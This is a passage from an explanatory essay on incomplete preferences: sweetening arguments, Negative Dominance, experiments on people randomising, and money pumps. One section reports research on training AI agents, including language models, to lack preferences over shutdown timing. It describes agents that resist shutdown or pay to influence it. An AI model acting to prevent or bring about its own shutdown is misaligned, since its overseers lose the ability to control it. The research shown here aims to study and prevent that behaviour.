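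To support this verdict without assuming it, Francis and Gustafsson ask whether the agent should care which side of the coin goes with which prize. Let N be going home with nothing, which is worse than the egg and worse than the album in every respect. Gaps play no part in comparing either prize with N, so the agent should not care whether a fair coin gives it the egg on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. The same is true of the album and nothing. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

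| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | N |
| G₂ | N | B | A |
| G₃ | B | N | A |
| G₄ | B | A | N |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between N and one of the prizes. Under the sure-thing principle, a state where two gambles agree shouldn't affect the comparison between them, so the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Those two agree in state 3, so we can ignore that state, and in the other states they differ only by a swap of the egg and the album. The agent therefore shouldn't care which side of the coin gives it the egg and which the album.

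Swapping the contents of the right box makes it give A on heads and B on tails, and the agent likes it exactly as much as before. The left box beats this swapped box on both heads and tails, so the agent must prefer the left box. Someone can still avoid this conclusion by rejecting the sure-thing principle, as some theorists do for reasons unrelated to gaps. It is harder to avoid it by saying that chances don't matter when prizes are unranked, because the argument uses chances only to compare each prize with getting nothing.

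### A gamble that beats what none of its prizes beats

Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which an agent that strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g must also strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. The agent can prefer the left box without violating this axiom, since it prefers A+ to A. The axiom allows any possible prize in one box to be compared with any possible prize in the other, even if the two prizes occur in different states.

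His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and giving up two apples for four oranges. If a fair coin decides which trade she makes, she gains on average one apple and one orange, and she would certainly prefer that to her present holdings. If she values gambles by their averages, she should take the gamble. But she will end up with only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she already has, so Negative Dominance rules out preferring the gamble.

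Lederman's main result is that independence and Negative Dominance can't both hold if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes and the gaps have a natural structure.

The agent with u₁ and u₂ shows the conflict only when a third kind of prize, the painting, is available besides the egg and the album. The egg scores 4 on u₁ and 1 on u₂, the album scores 2 and 4, and the painting scores 2.7 on both. A coin that gives the agent the egg 40% of the time and the album otherwise scores 2.8 on both functions, so the agent prefers the coin to the painting. Yet it has a gap between the painting and each of the coin's prizes, so it prefers the gamble to the painting without preferring either prize to the painting.

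Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence, and he proves that the resulting theory is consistent. Francis and Gustafsson think we must reject Negative Dominance instead. In their example, one option is a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday. The other is an even chance of two jobs, one paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly should prefer the first job, which is better than the average in both respects. But she may well not prefer it to getting either of the other jobs for certain.

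The job example explains where the preference comes from, and Lederman's point about going home with a single outcome does not rebut that explanation. The person cares about two things, and the gamble is expected to give her less of both. The same reasoning applies to the boxes. Any reason to favour the egg over the album counts equally for and against each box, which leaves only the dollar as a reason to choose between them.

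Negative Dominance also bears on the fourth reading of the toss. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album prefers neither of T's prizes to the egg, so preferring T to the egg would violate Negative Dominance. Whichever side is right about independence, then, an agent with a gap shouldn't strictly prefer the toss to both prizes.

### When "not worse" leads in a circle

A simple rule for comparing gambles is to prefer one that is never worse than the other and sometimes better. The rule is hard to fault when preferences are complete, but when some prizes are unranked, it produces a cycle of preferences if an unranked prize counts as "not worse". The lotteries below depend on one fair coin.

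| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| L | B- | A+ |
| A | A | A |
| M | A- | B+ |

1. The agent prefers B to L. On heads it prefers B to B-, and on tails B and A+ are unranked.
2. It prefers L to A. On heads B- and A are unranked, and on tails it prefers A+ to A.
3. It prefers A to M. On heads it prefers A to A-, and on tails A and B+ are unranked.
4. It prefers M to B. On heads A- and B are unranked, and on tails it prefers B+ to B.

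The first two steps alone are damaging, since by transitivity they imply that the agent prefers the album to the egg, when there was supposed to be a gap between them. The last two steps imply the opposite preference. Francis and Gustafsson give another cycle, using three gambles that each offer equal chances of A+, A and B and differ only in which state yields which prize. The rule makes the agent prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

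A weaker principle is that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. An agent that follows it need not prefer the left box. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, calls this the Never Worse Principle and argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys it will violate transitivity. He also thinks the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

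### What each way out costs

Someone who believes in gaps can keep independence, but must then give up Negative Dominance, and with it the idea that preferences between prizes limit preferences between gambles in this simple way. The agent takes the left box, has a set of utility functions and never wants the toss for its own sake. An observer who knows only how the agent chooses among sure prizes can't always predict which gambles it will prefer. This matters for any agent that has to act before it knows what offers will come later. Giving up Negative Dominance seems a minor loss when the gap arises because the agent cares about two things, such as salary and holidays. It is less clear why an agent should give it up if its gap has no such source and it simply doesn't rank the prizes.

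Keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence avoids that result, and the agent can still take the left box. But the agent then departs from expected utility theory on both completeness and independence, so it is no longer an ordinary utility maximiser apart from the gaps in its preferences. The theorem that represents those preferences with a set of utility functions also no longer applies.

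Letting the agent be neutral between the boxes has the most serious drawbacks. It conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, and the agent has to give up either transitivity or the sure-thing principle. The small-improvement argument assumes transitivity, so a defender who gives it up loses the usual reason for thinking that the agent isn't just indifferent.

Finally, one can conclude that rational agents don't have gaps, but the boxes don't force this conclusion. Every complete ranking that satisfies independence and prefers each prize with a dollar to the same prize without it puts the left box first, so the puzzle disappears if preferences are complete. Francis and Gustafsson themselves say it is far from clear whether rationality permits incomplete preferences. But an agent with a set of utility functions also takes the left box, and its preferences contain no cycle.

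## What experiments on people and trained agents show

Researchers have put people in roughly the position of the coin-tossing agent, usually with gambles for money instead of the egg and the album. To look for gaps in their preferences, some let subjects answer "I don't know", while others repeat the question or let subjects randomise. A separate group has trained artificial agents to choose at random.

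### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people on an online platform to compare gambles. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each subject compared both of these with 25 gambles in each of two rounds. In one round, subjects had to rank one gamble above the other. In the other round, they could also answer "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

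Nielsen and Rigotti had to give people a reason to answer "I don't know" honestly. They told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they had never seen. The algorithm ignored any question a subject answered "I don't know". Subjects therefore had a reason to report a clear ranking if they had one, and otherwise to say "I don't know" rather than mislead the algorithm with a guess.

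Of the 639 subjects, 252 (39%) answered "I don't know" at least once, but that answer made up only about 3% of all answers. The subjects who gave it did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times.

These subjects seem to have used "I don't know" to mean something other than "the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs, and "the same" about gambles with more similar payoffs. This is evidence against treating every missing preference as indifference.

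Answering "I don't know" is weaker evidence for a gap in preferences, since someone with a complete but hidden ranking could also say she doesn't know how she ranks two gambles. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects why they had given this answer, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which suggests that they may have preferred one. Only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. Halevy and colleagues raise a different problem: subjects had no way to teach the algorithm to randomise. Someone who preferred a coin toss to either gamble could not say so, and might have settled for "I don't know".

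Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether the missing rankings came from doubt about how likely the word of the day was to be a verb. Of the subjects who were sure of that probability, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. In a version with known probabilities, the figure was 37%. Most of the missing rankings therefore seem to come from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they like. That makes these subjects more like the agent with the egg and the album, who doesn't lack information.

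### From 39 percent to 98 percent

The same experiment also produced a much higher figure. Nielsen and Rigotti compared the strict preferences that subjects reported when free to say otherwise with the choices the same subjects made when forced. The two disagreed 14% of the time. If a single reversal counts as a sign of unreported incompleteness, 95% of subjects showed it. Adding the subjects who reported incompleteness directly brings the total to 98%.

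This total depends heavily on the number of questions. A typical subject reported about 45 strict preferences, and each was a chance to show a reversal. Someone with complete preferences who pressed the wrong button or misread a gamble 7% of the time would have a 96% chance of showing at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. So we can't infer from the 98% figure how many people have gaps in their preferences.

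The pattern of reversals across questions is better evidence. The gambles that led some subjects to say "I don't know" were largely the same ones that led others to reverse themselves, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that reversals reflect gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of. But they accept that random variation in a person's preferences could also produce reversals. A question that is hard for any reason would also produce both responses.

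Forcing people to choose also made their answers less consistent. Cycles appeared in 4.0% of the forced comparisons, but in only 1.7% of those where subjects freely reported strict preferences. The second figure rises to 3.3% if cycles involving reported indifference are included. Of the forced cycles, 29% included a pair that the subject had elsewhere called equal or said she couldn't rank, as did 22% of the comparisons without a cycle. Indifference and inability to rank can therefore explain only some of the inconsistency.

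### Asking again, and offering a mixture

In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times. In one treatment, they told subjects in advance that each choice would come up three times (Qiu, 2016, *Completing incomplete preferences*). Nielsen and Rigotti report that 70% of the subjects gave different answers to the same question. According to Halevy and colleagues, people switched more often when the comparison was hard.

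A subject who switches answers when the question is repeated is not following a fixed ranking or sticking to the result of an earlier coin toss. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain the switch, since these subjects knew the question would return. But a subject might switch because she is indifferent, because she has a gap in her preferences and tosses a coin each time, or because she wants a mixture of the options. If the experimenter will pay for one answer picked at random, she can create a lottery between the options by varying her answers.

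In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva gave subjects a list of choices in which one option improved from row to row, and let them randomise in any row. This tests sweetening directly, since an indifferent subject should randomise in at most one row. Nielsen and Rigotti report that between 50% and 75% of subjects randomised in several consecutive rows. That counts against indifference, but subjects who prefer randomising to choosing either option could do the same.

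Qiu ran a similar experiment and recorded the odds that subjects chose. They could divide the probability any way they liked between 20 euros in a month and a smaller or equal sum immediately. The median subject's chance of getting the delayed 20 euros changed as follows:

| Immediate payment | Median chance given to 20 euros in a month |
|---|---|
| 15 euros or less | 100% |
| 16 euros | 95.5% |
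| 17 euros | 87% |
| 18 euros | 65% |
| 19 euros | 45% |
| 20 euros | 0% |

The coin-tossing agent would have kept the chance at 50% over some range of payments, but Qiu's subjects adjusted it with almost every extra euro. The medians included 87% and 65%, so at least some subjects must have deliberately chosen odds other than 0%, 50% or 100%.

Qiu explains this by modelling a person who has several utility functions and is cautious about relying on any one of them. This person calculates an option's expected utility under each function, transforms the results to give low ones extra weight, and averages them. This turns an incomplete ranking into a complete one that favours mixtures. If this explanation is right, incomplete preferences and the wish for a coin toss aren't rival explanations of these subjects' behaviour, because the subjects want a toss as a way to deal with their incomplete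 preferences.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment that Halevy and colleagues describe. Subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball, drawn from an urn with unknown contents, with a series of lotteries whose chances of winning were known. They could choose to mix the bet with the lottery. Cettolin and Riedl then measured how much subjects would pay for the mixture.

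Indifference can't explain why someone randomises over a whole range of winning chances, and someone who prefers to randomise should be willing to pay something for it. Cettolin and Riedl therefore counted a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, Cettolin and Riedl concluded that incompleteness explains some of the randomising, while other subjects prefer to randomise.

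People may also value a coin toss because it spares them a decision. Qiu cites experiments by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues in which some people preferred to let an external device, such as a coin, choose between two risky options. The experimenters attributed this to a dislike of responsibility. A person with this motive values the toss because it relieves her of responsibility, not because it gives her a 50% chance of each prize.

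### Bets on which shape is larger

Halevy and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether a complete ranking could explain why people randomise. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto twelve pairs of shapes, and a correct bet on which shape was larger could win 30 Canadian dollars. The prize was always the same, so any difficulty in choosing had to come from the students' beliefs about the shapes.

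For each pair, the students could bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape, or choose the odds of a random draw between the two bets. They also compared each bet with lotteries that offered a known chance of the same $30. A student could name either an exact chance at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery or a range. If the lottery's chance fell within her range, the computer gave her the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

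Suppose a student names the range from 45% to 55% for both bets. It looks as if she might just be someone who likes to mix, but no complete ranking of the usual kind fits these answers:

1. With a 55% lottery on offer, she chose an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left shape. If her preferences are complete, she must rank that mixture at least as high as the lottery alone. The same goes for the bet on the right shape.
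2. Theories of people who like to mix assume *convexity*, which means that mixing two options never gives something worse than a third option if each of the two is at least as good as the third. So an even mixture of her two mixtures must also be at least as good as the 55% lottery.
3. Half the time, this final mixture gives her the 55% lottery. The other half, it gives her one of the two bets at random, which wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance of winning is 52.5%.

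She would have to rank a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as high as a 55% chance, even though she wants to win. A student with a gap in her preferences avoids this contradiction at the first step, because she can accept a mixture without ranking it as high as the lottery.

The students' answers fitted ordinary expected utility in 53% of rounds. They gave a range for at least one bet in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds no complete and convex preferences could explain their answers. The students chose to randomise between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of this randomising to indifference and 30% to incompleteness, and say that complete and convex preferences could explain the other 38%.

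They regard the 30% as a lower bound, since someone with a gap can still happen to give answers consistent with a complete ranking. But the test assumes convexity and a weak form of transitivity, so a student could fail it by violating either. About four of the 30 percentage points come from rounds in which the student gave two exact chances that fitted no model, which may simply be mistakes. Halevy and colleagues checked for confusion and found similar rates among students who had done well on a quiz about the rules.

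Two of the pairs show how indifference and incompleteness can differ. One was a pair of squares, and the other was a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Students were about equally good at finding the larger shape in each pair, but judging a rectangle's area means combining two lengths.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Students who bet correctly, on average | 58.1% | 55.3% |
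| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Answers fitted no complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

A record of correct and incorrect bets would look almost the same for the two pairs. But many students treated the bets on the squares as equal, while more of them seemed unable to compare the bets on the rectangles. The egg and the album are more like the rectangles, since they differ in several ways. However, the students were uncertain about a fact that measuring the shapes' areas would have settled, whereas no measurement would settle which prize the agent prefers.

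### An arbitrary answer that lasts

If people tossed a new coin for every choice, their answers would never become consistent. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published experiments in which an arbitrary first answer influenced later ones. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, and to say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students then named the most they would pay for each product.

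Students with high numbers offered far more. The fifth with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the differences between them made sense.

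The agent that remembers its toss behaves in much the same way. Someone who saw only one student's prices could easily mistake them for a stable set of values. The experiment is evidence that the student didn't already have a precise valuation in mind, because a social security number shouldn't affect one. It doesn't show that she had a gap in her preferences between two products, since the number shifted how much money she would give for each of them.

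### Training an agent to toss

Elliott Thornley and his collaborators want to build artificial agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences. An agent that prefers to run for longer may resist shutdown, and one that prefers to run for a shorter time may misbehave to get itself shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but never between runs of different lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the aim as an agent that randomises among the available lengths, with no tendency to extend or shorten them.

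Several theorems imply that agents meeting certain conditions, including completeness, will often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. Thornley and colleagues therefore give up completeness. They want a much wider gap than the one between the egg and the album. A large enough sum of money would settle that choice, but no improvement to a long run should make their agent reliably choose it over a short one.

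They tested the idea in a gridworld, where a simulated agent moves on a small grid of squares and collects coins of different values. The run ends after a few moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. In the main example, the agent can get a coin worth 3 if it presses the button and a coin worth 2 if it doesn't. An agent that gets the usual reward, equal to the value of the coins it collects, learns to press the button almost every time.

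To make the agent toss, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward for a run length that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and for each coin in the i-th run it receives

λ^(N - (i-1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, and k is the number of possible lengths. N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, set at 0.9. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward, even though the long run has a better coin.

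With two possible lengths, the first run has a multiplier of 1. If the agent chooses the same length in the second run, the multiplier is 0.9^½, or about 0.95. If it switches, the multiplier is 0.9^-½, or about 1.05. An agent that chose the same length in 64 consecutive runs would get less than 4% of the basic reward in the last one.

The agent could earn the most by alternating, but it can't tell which run it is in or remember what it chose before, so it can only set the probability of choosing each length. If it chooses the long run with probability p each time, its first two choices differ with probability 2p(1-p), which is highest when p is one half. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of two or more runs, an agent that maximises this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as many coins as it can in runs of either length. In the terms used here, it is a fresh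 toss agent, because the training leaves it no record of earlier tosses.

They measure how evenly the agent tosses with a score they call neutrality, which is the entropy of its choices between lengths:

-(p log₂ p + (1-p) log₂(1-p)).

An agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, one that always chooses the same length scores 0, and one that chooses the same length 89% of the time still scores 0.5. A second score, usefulness, is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

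They trained ten agents with each reward. The agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality, about what a coin weighted 54 to 46 would score, and 0.90 for usefulness. The agents with the usual reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. Agents learned to collect coins about as quickly with the new reward as with the usual one.

### Random choice or insensitivity to sweetening?

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent that chooses between two lengths at random lacks a preference between them. But an indifferent agent would get the same scores, so researchers would still need a sweetening test to tell a preferential gap from indifference.

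One of their experiments resembles such a test, but they trained new agents for each pair of coin values, so no agent ever faced a choice that had been sweetened after its training. The experiment instead shows how uneven the rewards can be in training before the toss becomes very lopsided. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100, this time without dividing by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10.

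The small-improvement argument requires one trained agent and three offers: a short run, a long run with a coin worth 1, and a long run with a coin worth 3. Suppose the agent always takes the long run with the better coin over the other long run, but chooses at random between the short run and either long one. Then it isn't indifferent between short and long runs. The main experiment provides part of this evidence, since the agents reliably collected the better coin once they had pressed the button. But they could always reach the better coin in a long run, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if only the worse one were there.

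The training could also have given the agent a preference for the toss itself. Over a series of runs, tossing earns more reward than always choosing the same length, so an agent that came to value whatever the reward measures would have a reason to prefer an even chance of each length to either one for certain. Whether agents this simple have such a preference may be a question with no answer, because each agent is only a table of probabilities for moving up, down, left or right from each position.

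### Neural networks and language models

The first agents were trained and tested in the same gridworld, so they could have memorized one set of moves. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 with new layouts. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of gridworlds, each with five possible courses of action.

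| Agent trained with the new reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same gridworld | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new gridworlds | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Neural network (A2C), new gridworlds | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language model, new prompts | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The networks also scored higher on usefulness than networks trained with the usual reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps a network from fitting its training gridworlds too closely.

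This is closer to a test of sweetening, because the same network faces coins of many different values. But an average of 0.75 could mean that the network chooses with odds of about 79 to 21 in every gridworld, or that it chooses with even odds in three quarters of them and always makes the same choice in the rest. In the second case, the coins' values might determine the choices that don't vary. Testing this would require changing the value of a single coin in a gridworld and comparing the odds before and after.

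A post about the same project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, adds a test in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happens. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent without a preference between earlier and later shutdown shouldn't do this. An agent that did would be like someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it, when she could have just picked the option she wanted. They call this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

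The training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama.

This is a large change on a kind of question the models hadn't trained on. But they still paid about a quarter of the time, and an agent that meets the theory's conditions would never pay. A refusal to pay also doesn't show whether an agent has a gap in its preferences or is indifferent, since an indifferent agent has no reason to pay either.

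### What forced choices leave out

When people with no ranking between two options have to choose, they may not pick each one equally often. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. Two groups answered the same 15 questions, but one group of 62 people could answer that a coin should decide, while another group of 60 had to name a patient.

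| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could ask for a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to name a patient | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The first group asked for a coin in 30% of its answers. If the second group had been equally undecided and had guessed in those cases, the more popular patient would have received about 77% of its votes. If the undecided had instead split like those in the first group who named a patient, the figure would have been 89%. The actual figure was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions statistically.

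Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the undecided answers must have gone to the more popular patient about 71% of the time. So asking for a coin doesn't mean a person would choose at random without one. She may lean towards one patient and still not want to make the decision herself. These were hypothetical choices about strangers, where people have more reason to avoid responsibility than when choosing between two prizes for themselves.

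A record of forced choices would contain only the second row of that table, so it wouldn't show which answers came from people who would rather have tossed a coin. Nielsen and Rigotti think this does little harm in simple experiments on gambles, because people rarely say that they can't rank two options. But a subject who chooses the same gamble every time may have a settled preference, or may be repeating an arbitrary first answer. Rerunning her first choice would help to tell these apart. Researchers can't do that with people, but they can restore a trained agent to an earlier state as often as necessary.

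## How much the agent can be made to lose, and rules that prevent it

We often can't tell from an agent's choices whether it has a gap in its preferences. Another way to argue against gaps is with a money pump, a series of offers in which the gaps lead the agent to lose something it values.

The first money pump, from 1955, exploited cyclic preferences. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells the example. Mr S. would rather be a full professor on $5,000 than an associate professor on $5,500, and would rather be an associate professor on $5,500 than an assistant professor on $6,000. But he would also rather be the assistant professor than the full professor. His head of department charges him $25 for each trade to a post he prefers, until he is back in his original post with less money. The coin-tossing agent has no such cycle, so a dealer can exploit only the choices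 where it has no preference.

### Two short pumps

Suppose the agent owns the egg (A) and treats each offer as a choice between keeping what it has and swapping. In the souring pump, a dealer offers the album (B) for the egg. If the agent accepts, the dealer then offers the egg less a dollar (A-) for the album. In the sweetening pump, the second offer is instead the egg plus a dollar (A+). Assume for now that the agent doesn't think about later offers when it chooses.

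The fresh toss agent refuses the album half the time. Otherwise it tosses again, so in the souring pump it ends with the album a quarter of the time and with A- another quarter. It loses when it ends with A-, since it could have kept the plain egg. In the sweetening pump, it loses when it keeps the plain egg, because two trades would have given it the same egg and a dollar.

The remembered toss agent never ends with A-. It only reaches the second offer if its first toss put the album above the egg, and since it ranks the egg above A-, it then refuses to trade the album for A-. But its memory doesn't help in the sweetening pump. If the first toss favours the egg, the agent keeps the egg and is never offered A+.

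The agent that draws a ranking never ends with A- either. Suppose its ranking is equally likely to put the album above all the eggs or below them all. If the album is at the bottom and the agent considers each offer as it comes, it refuses the album and misses the dollar. If it knows both offers in advance, it accepts the album in order to get A+. Every ranking it could draw puts A+ above A, so it then never ends with A.

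| Agent | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh toss | A ½, B ¼, A- ¼ | A ½, B ¼, A+ ¼ |
| Remembered toss | A ½, B ½ | A ½, B ¼, A+ ¼ |
| Drawn ranking, one offer at a time | A ½, B ½ | A ½, B ½ |
| Drawn ranking with foresight | A ½, B ½ | B ½, A+ ½ |

Foresight alone doesn't solve the fresh toss agent's problem. Take the two utility functions from earlier, on which the egg scores 4 and 1, the album scores 2 and 4, and each dollar adds or subtracts 1. If the agent knows it will toss a coin at the second offer in the souring pump, it knows that accepting the first offer gives it an even chance of B or A-. That lottery scores 2.5 and 2, which is worse than the egg on the first function and better on the second, so there is still a gap and the agent has no preference about the first trade. The same is true in the sweetening pump, where the lottery scores 3.5 and 3.

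### A hundred offers

Now suppose the dealer offers a hundred times in a row to swap the agent's current prize for the other one, charging a dollar per swap. Earlier payments lower the scores of both prizes equally, so the agent faces the same kind of gap every time. The fresh toss agent accepts about half the offers and pays $50 on average. The standard deviation is $5, and the chance that the dealer collects less than $35 is below one in a thousand.

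Not all of this money is a loss by the agent's own standards. After one swap it has the album and a dollar less, which it doesn't rank below the egg. But after a second swap it has the egg back and is two dollars poorer. After an even number of swaps, the agent has wasted everything it paid, and after an odd number, everything except the first dollar. Its average avoidable loss is therefore $49.50.

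An agent that is exactly indifferent between the egg and the album refuses all hundred offers, because it prefers either prize to the other minus a dollar. If a swap were free, it might toss a coin to decide.

The remembered-toss agent pays at most once. Its first toss is between the egg and the album less a dollar. If the toss picks the egg, the agent refuses the same offer the other ninety-nine times. If the toss picks the album, the agent pays the dollar and then refuses to swap back for the egg less two dollars, because it now ranks the album less a dollar above the egg, and the egg above the egg less two dollars. On average it pays 50 cents. An agent that draws a ranking also pays at most once, and only if it ranks the album less a dollar above the egg.

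### Permitted losses

Ruth Chang described the souring pump in 1997. Martin Peterson has since used what he calls a weak money pump to argue that we should reject any theory of choice that even permits an agent to make choices it knows will lead to a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson likewise assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because an agent can lose to a better-informed dealer without being irrational.

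The usual reply distinguishes *forcing* money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require every losing step, from *non-forcing* ones, in which they only permit some of those steps. The souring pump is non-forcing, because the agent could keep the album at the second offer without going against any preference. Gustafsson accepts this, and adds that such a pump is a poor scheme for a dealer, because the dealer may end up just exchanging an album for an egg.

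That last point is less reassuring when the dealer can repeat the offer. The agent is not forced to make any single swap in the series of a hundred, but the dealer is almost certain to make money from the fresh toss agent. The agent loses money because it has a gap in its preferences and also tosses a new coin each time. An agent with the same gap that always kept what it had would pay nothing.

A separate question is whether the loss shows that the preferences are defective. Levy treats vulnerability to a money pump as a sign of an underlying defect rather than the defect itself. He quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who made the same point about betting by noting that there aren't many sneaky bookmakers and that one can refuse to deal with them. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson located the defect of cyclic preferences in a single choice from all three options, where Mr S. prefers another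 post to whichever one he takes. Levy doubts that preferences between pairs determine what someone prefers in a choice among three. But even if they do, the coin-tossing agent doesn't have this problem. Offered A, B and A- together, it can take A or B, because it prefers none of the options to either of them.

### A pump designed to force the agent

*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore gives a longer pump, in which a cautious agent has to pay. The version here, for the egg and the album, uses small amounts because our agent's gap closes once the egg costs two dollars. The agent starts with the egg. It knows all four offers in advance, but receives each one only if it has refused the earlier ones.

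1. Pay 50 cents to be rid of the dealer, and keep the egg.
2. Pay a dollar to be rid of the dealer, and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album, free of charge.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay 50 cents.

An agent that refuses every offer keeps the egg for free. But suppose the agent works backwards from the last offer and follows a principle of caution, stopping whenever going on could lead to something worse than stopping now and couldn't lead to anything better.

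- At the fourth offer it has a gap between the egg and the album less 50 cents, so it might take either.
- At the third offer, going on could therefore leave it with the album less 50 cents, which is worse than the album. It couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album. So it would take the album.
- At the second offer, it is in effect choosing between the egg less a dollar and the album. There is a gap here too, so it might take either.
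- At the first offer, going on could leave it with the egg less a dollar, which is worse than the egg less 50 cents, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less 50 cents. So it pays the 50 cents.

A fresh toss agent that ignored this reasoning and tossed at every offer would also do badly. In 13 cases out of 16, it would end with something worse than it could have had.

The cautious agent's preferences alone don't make it pay. If it knows that it would toss a fair coin at the fourth offer, refusing the third gives it an even chance of the egg or the album less 50 cents. That lottery scores 2.75 and 2.25 on the two functions, while the album scores 2 and 4, so the agent has no preference for stopping. The principle of caution depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. The pump forces a loss only on an agent that also accepts this principle.

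Gustafsson has an argument for the principle. Suppose an agent makes both trades in the souring pump and ends with A-, which is worse than the egg it could have kept. The sequence of choices was irrational, and he thinks at least one choice in it must have been irrational too. Otherwise, calling the sequence irrational would give the agent no guidance, since nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. He thinks the second choice was rational, because the egg was no longer available and the agent took something it didn't rank below the album, so the first choice must have been irrational. Whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent believes it will do later, but not on what it actually does. So the first trade was irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

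An opponent can accept that one of the two choices was a mistake but say it was the second. The opponent then needs a rule under which an agent's earlier choices affect what it should do now.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes such a rule. If the agent has turned down an option X, it won't later choose anything it strictly disprefers to X. In the souring pump, an agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. It prefers the egg to A-, so it refuses the second trade.

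The rule also caps the loss over the hundred offers at one dollar. The agent can toss a coin over the first swap, since it doesn't rank the album less a dollar below the egg. Once it has paid, swapping back would leave it with the egg less two dollars, which is worse than the egg it turned down, so it keeps the album however many more offers the dealer makes. An agent that tosses a coin at each offer until it accepts is almost certain to pay within a hundred offers, so its average payment is close to the full dollar. But it doesn't rank what it ends up with below the egg, so it hasn't lost by its own standards.

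This agent only keeps a record of the options it has turned down. It doesn't come to rank the album above the egg, as the remembered toss agent does. If its first swap had been free, the rule would still let it swap back for free.

Thornley shows that a rule like this doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z.

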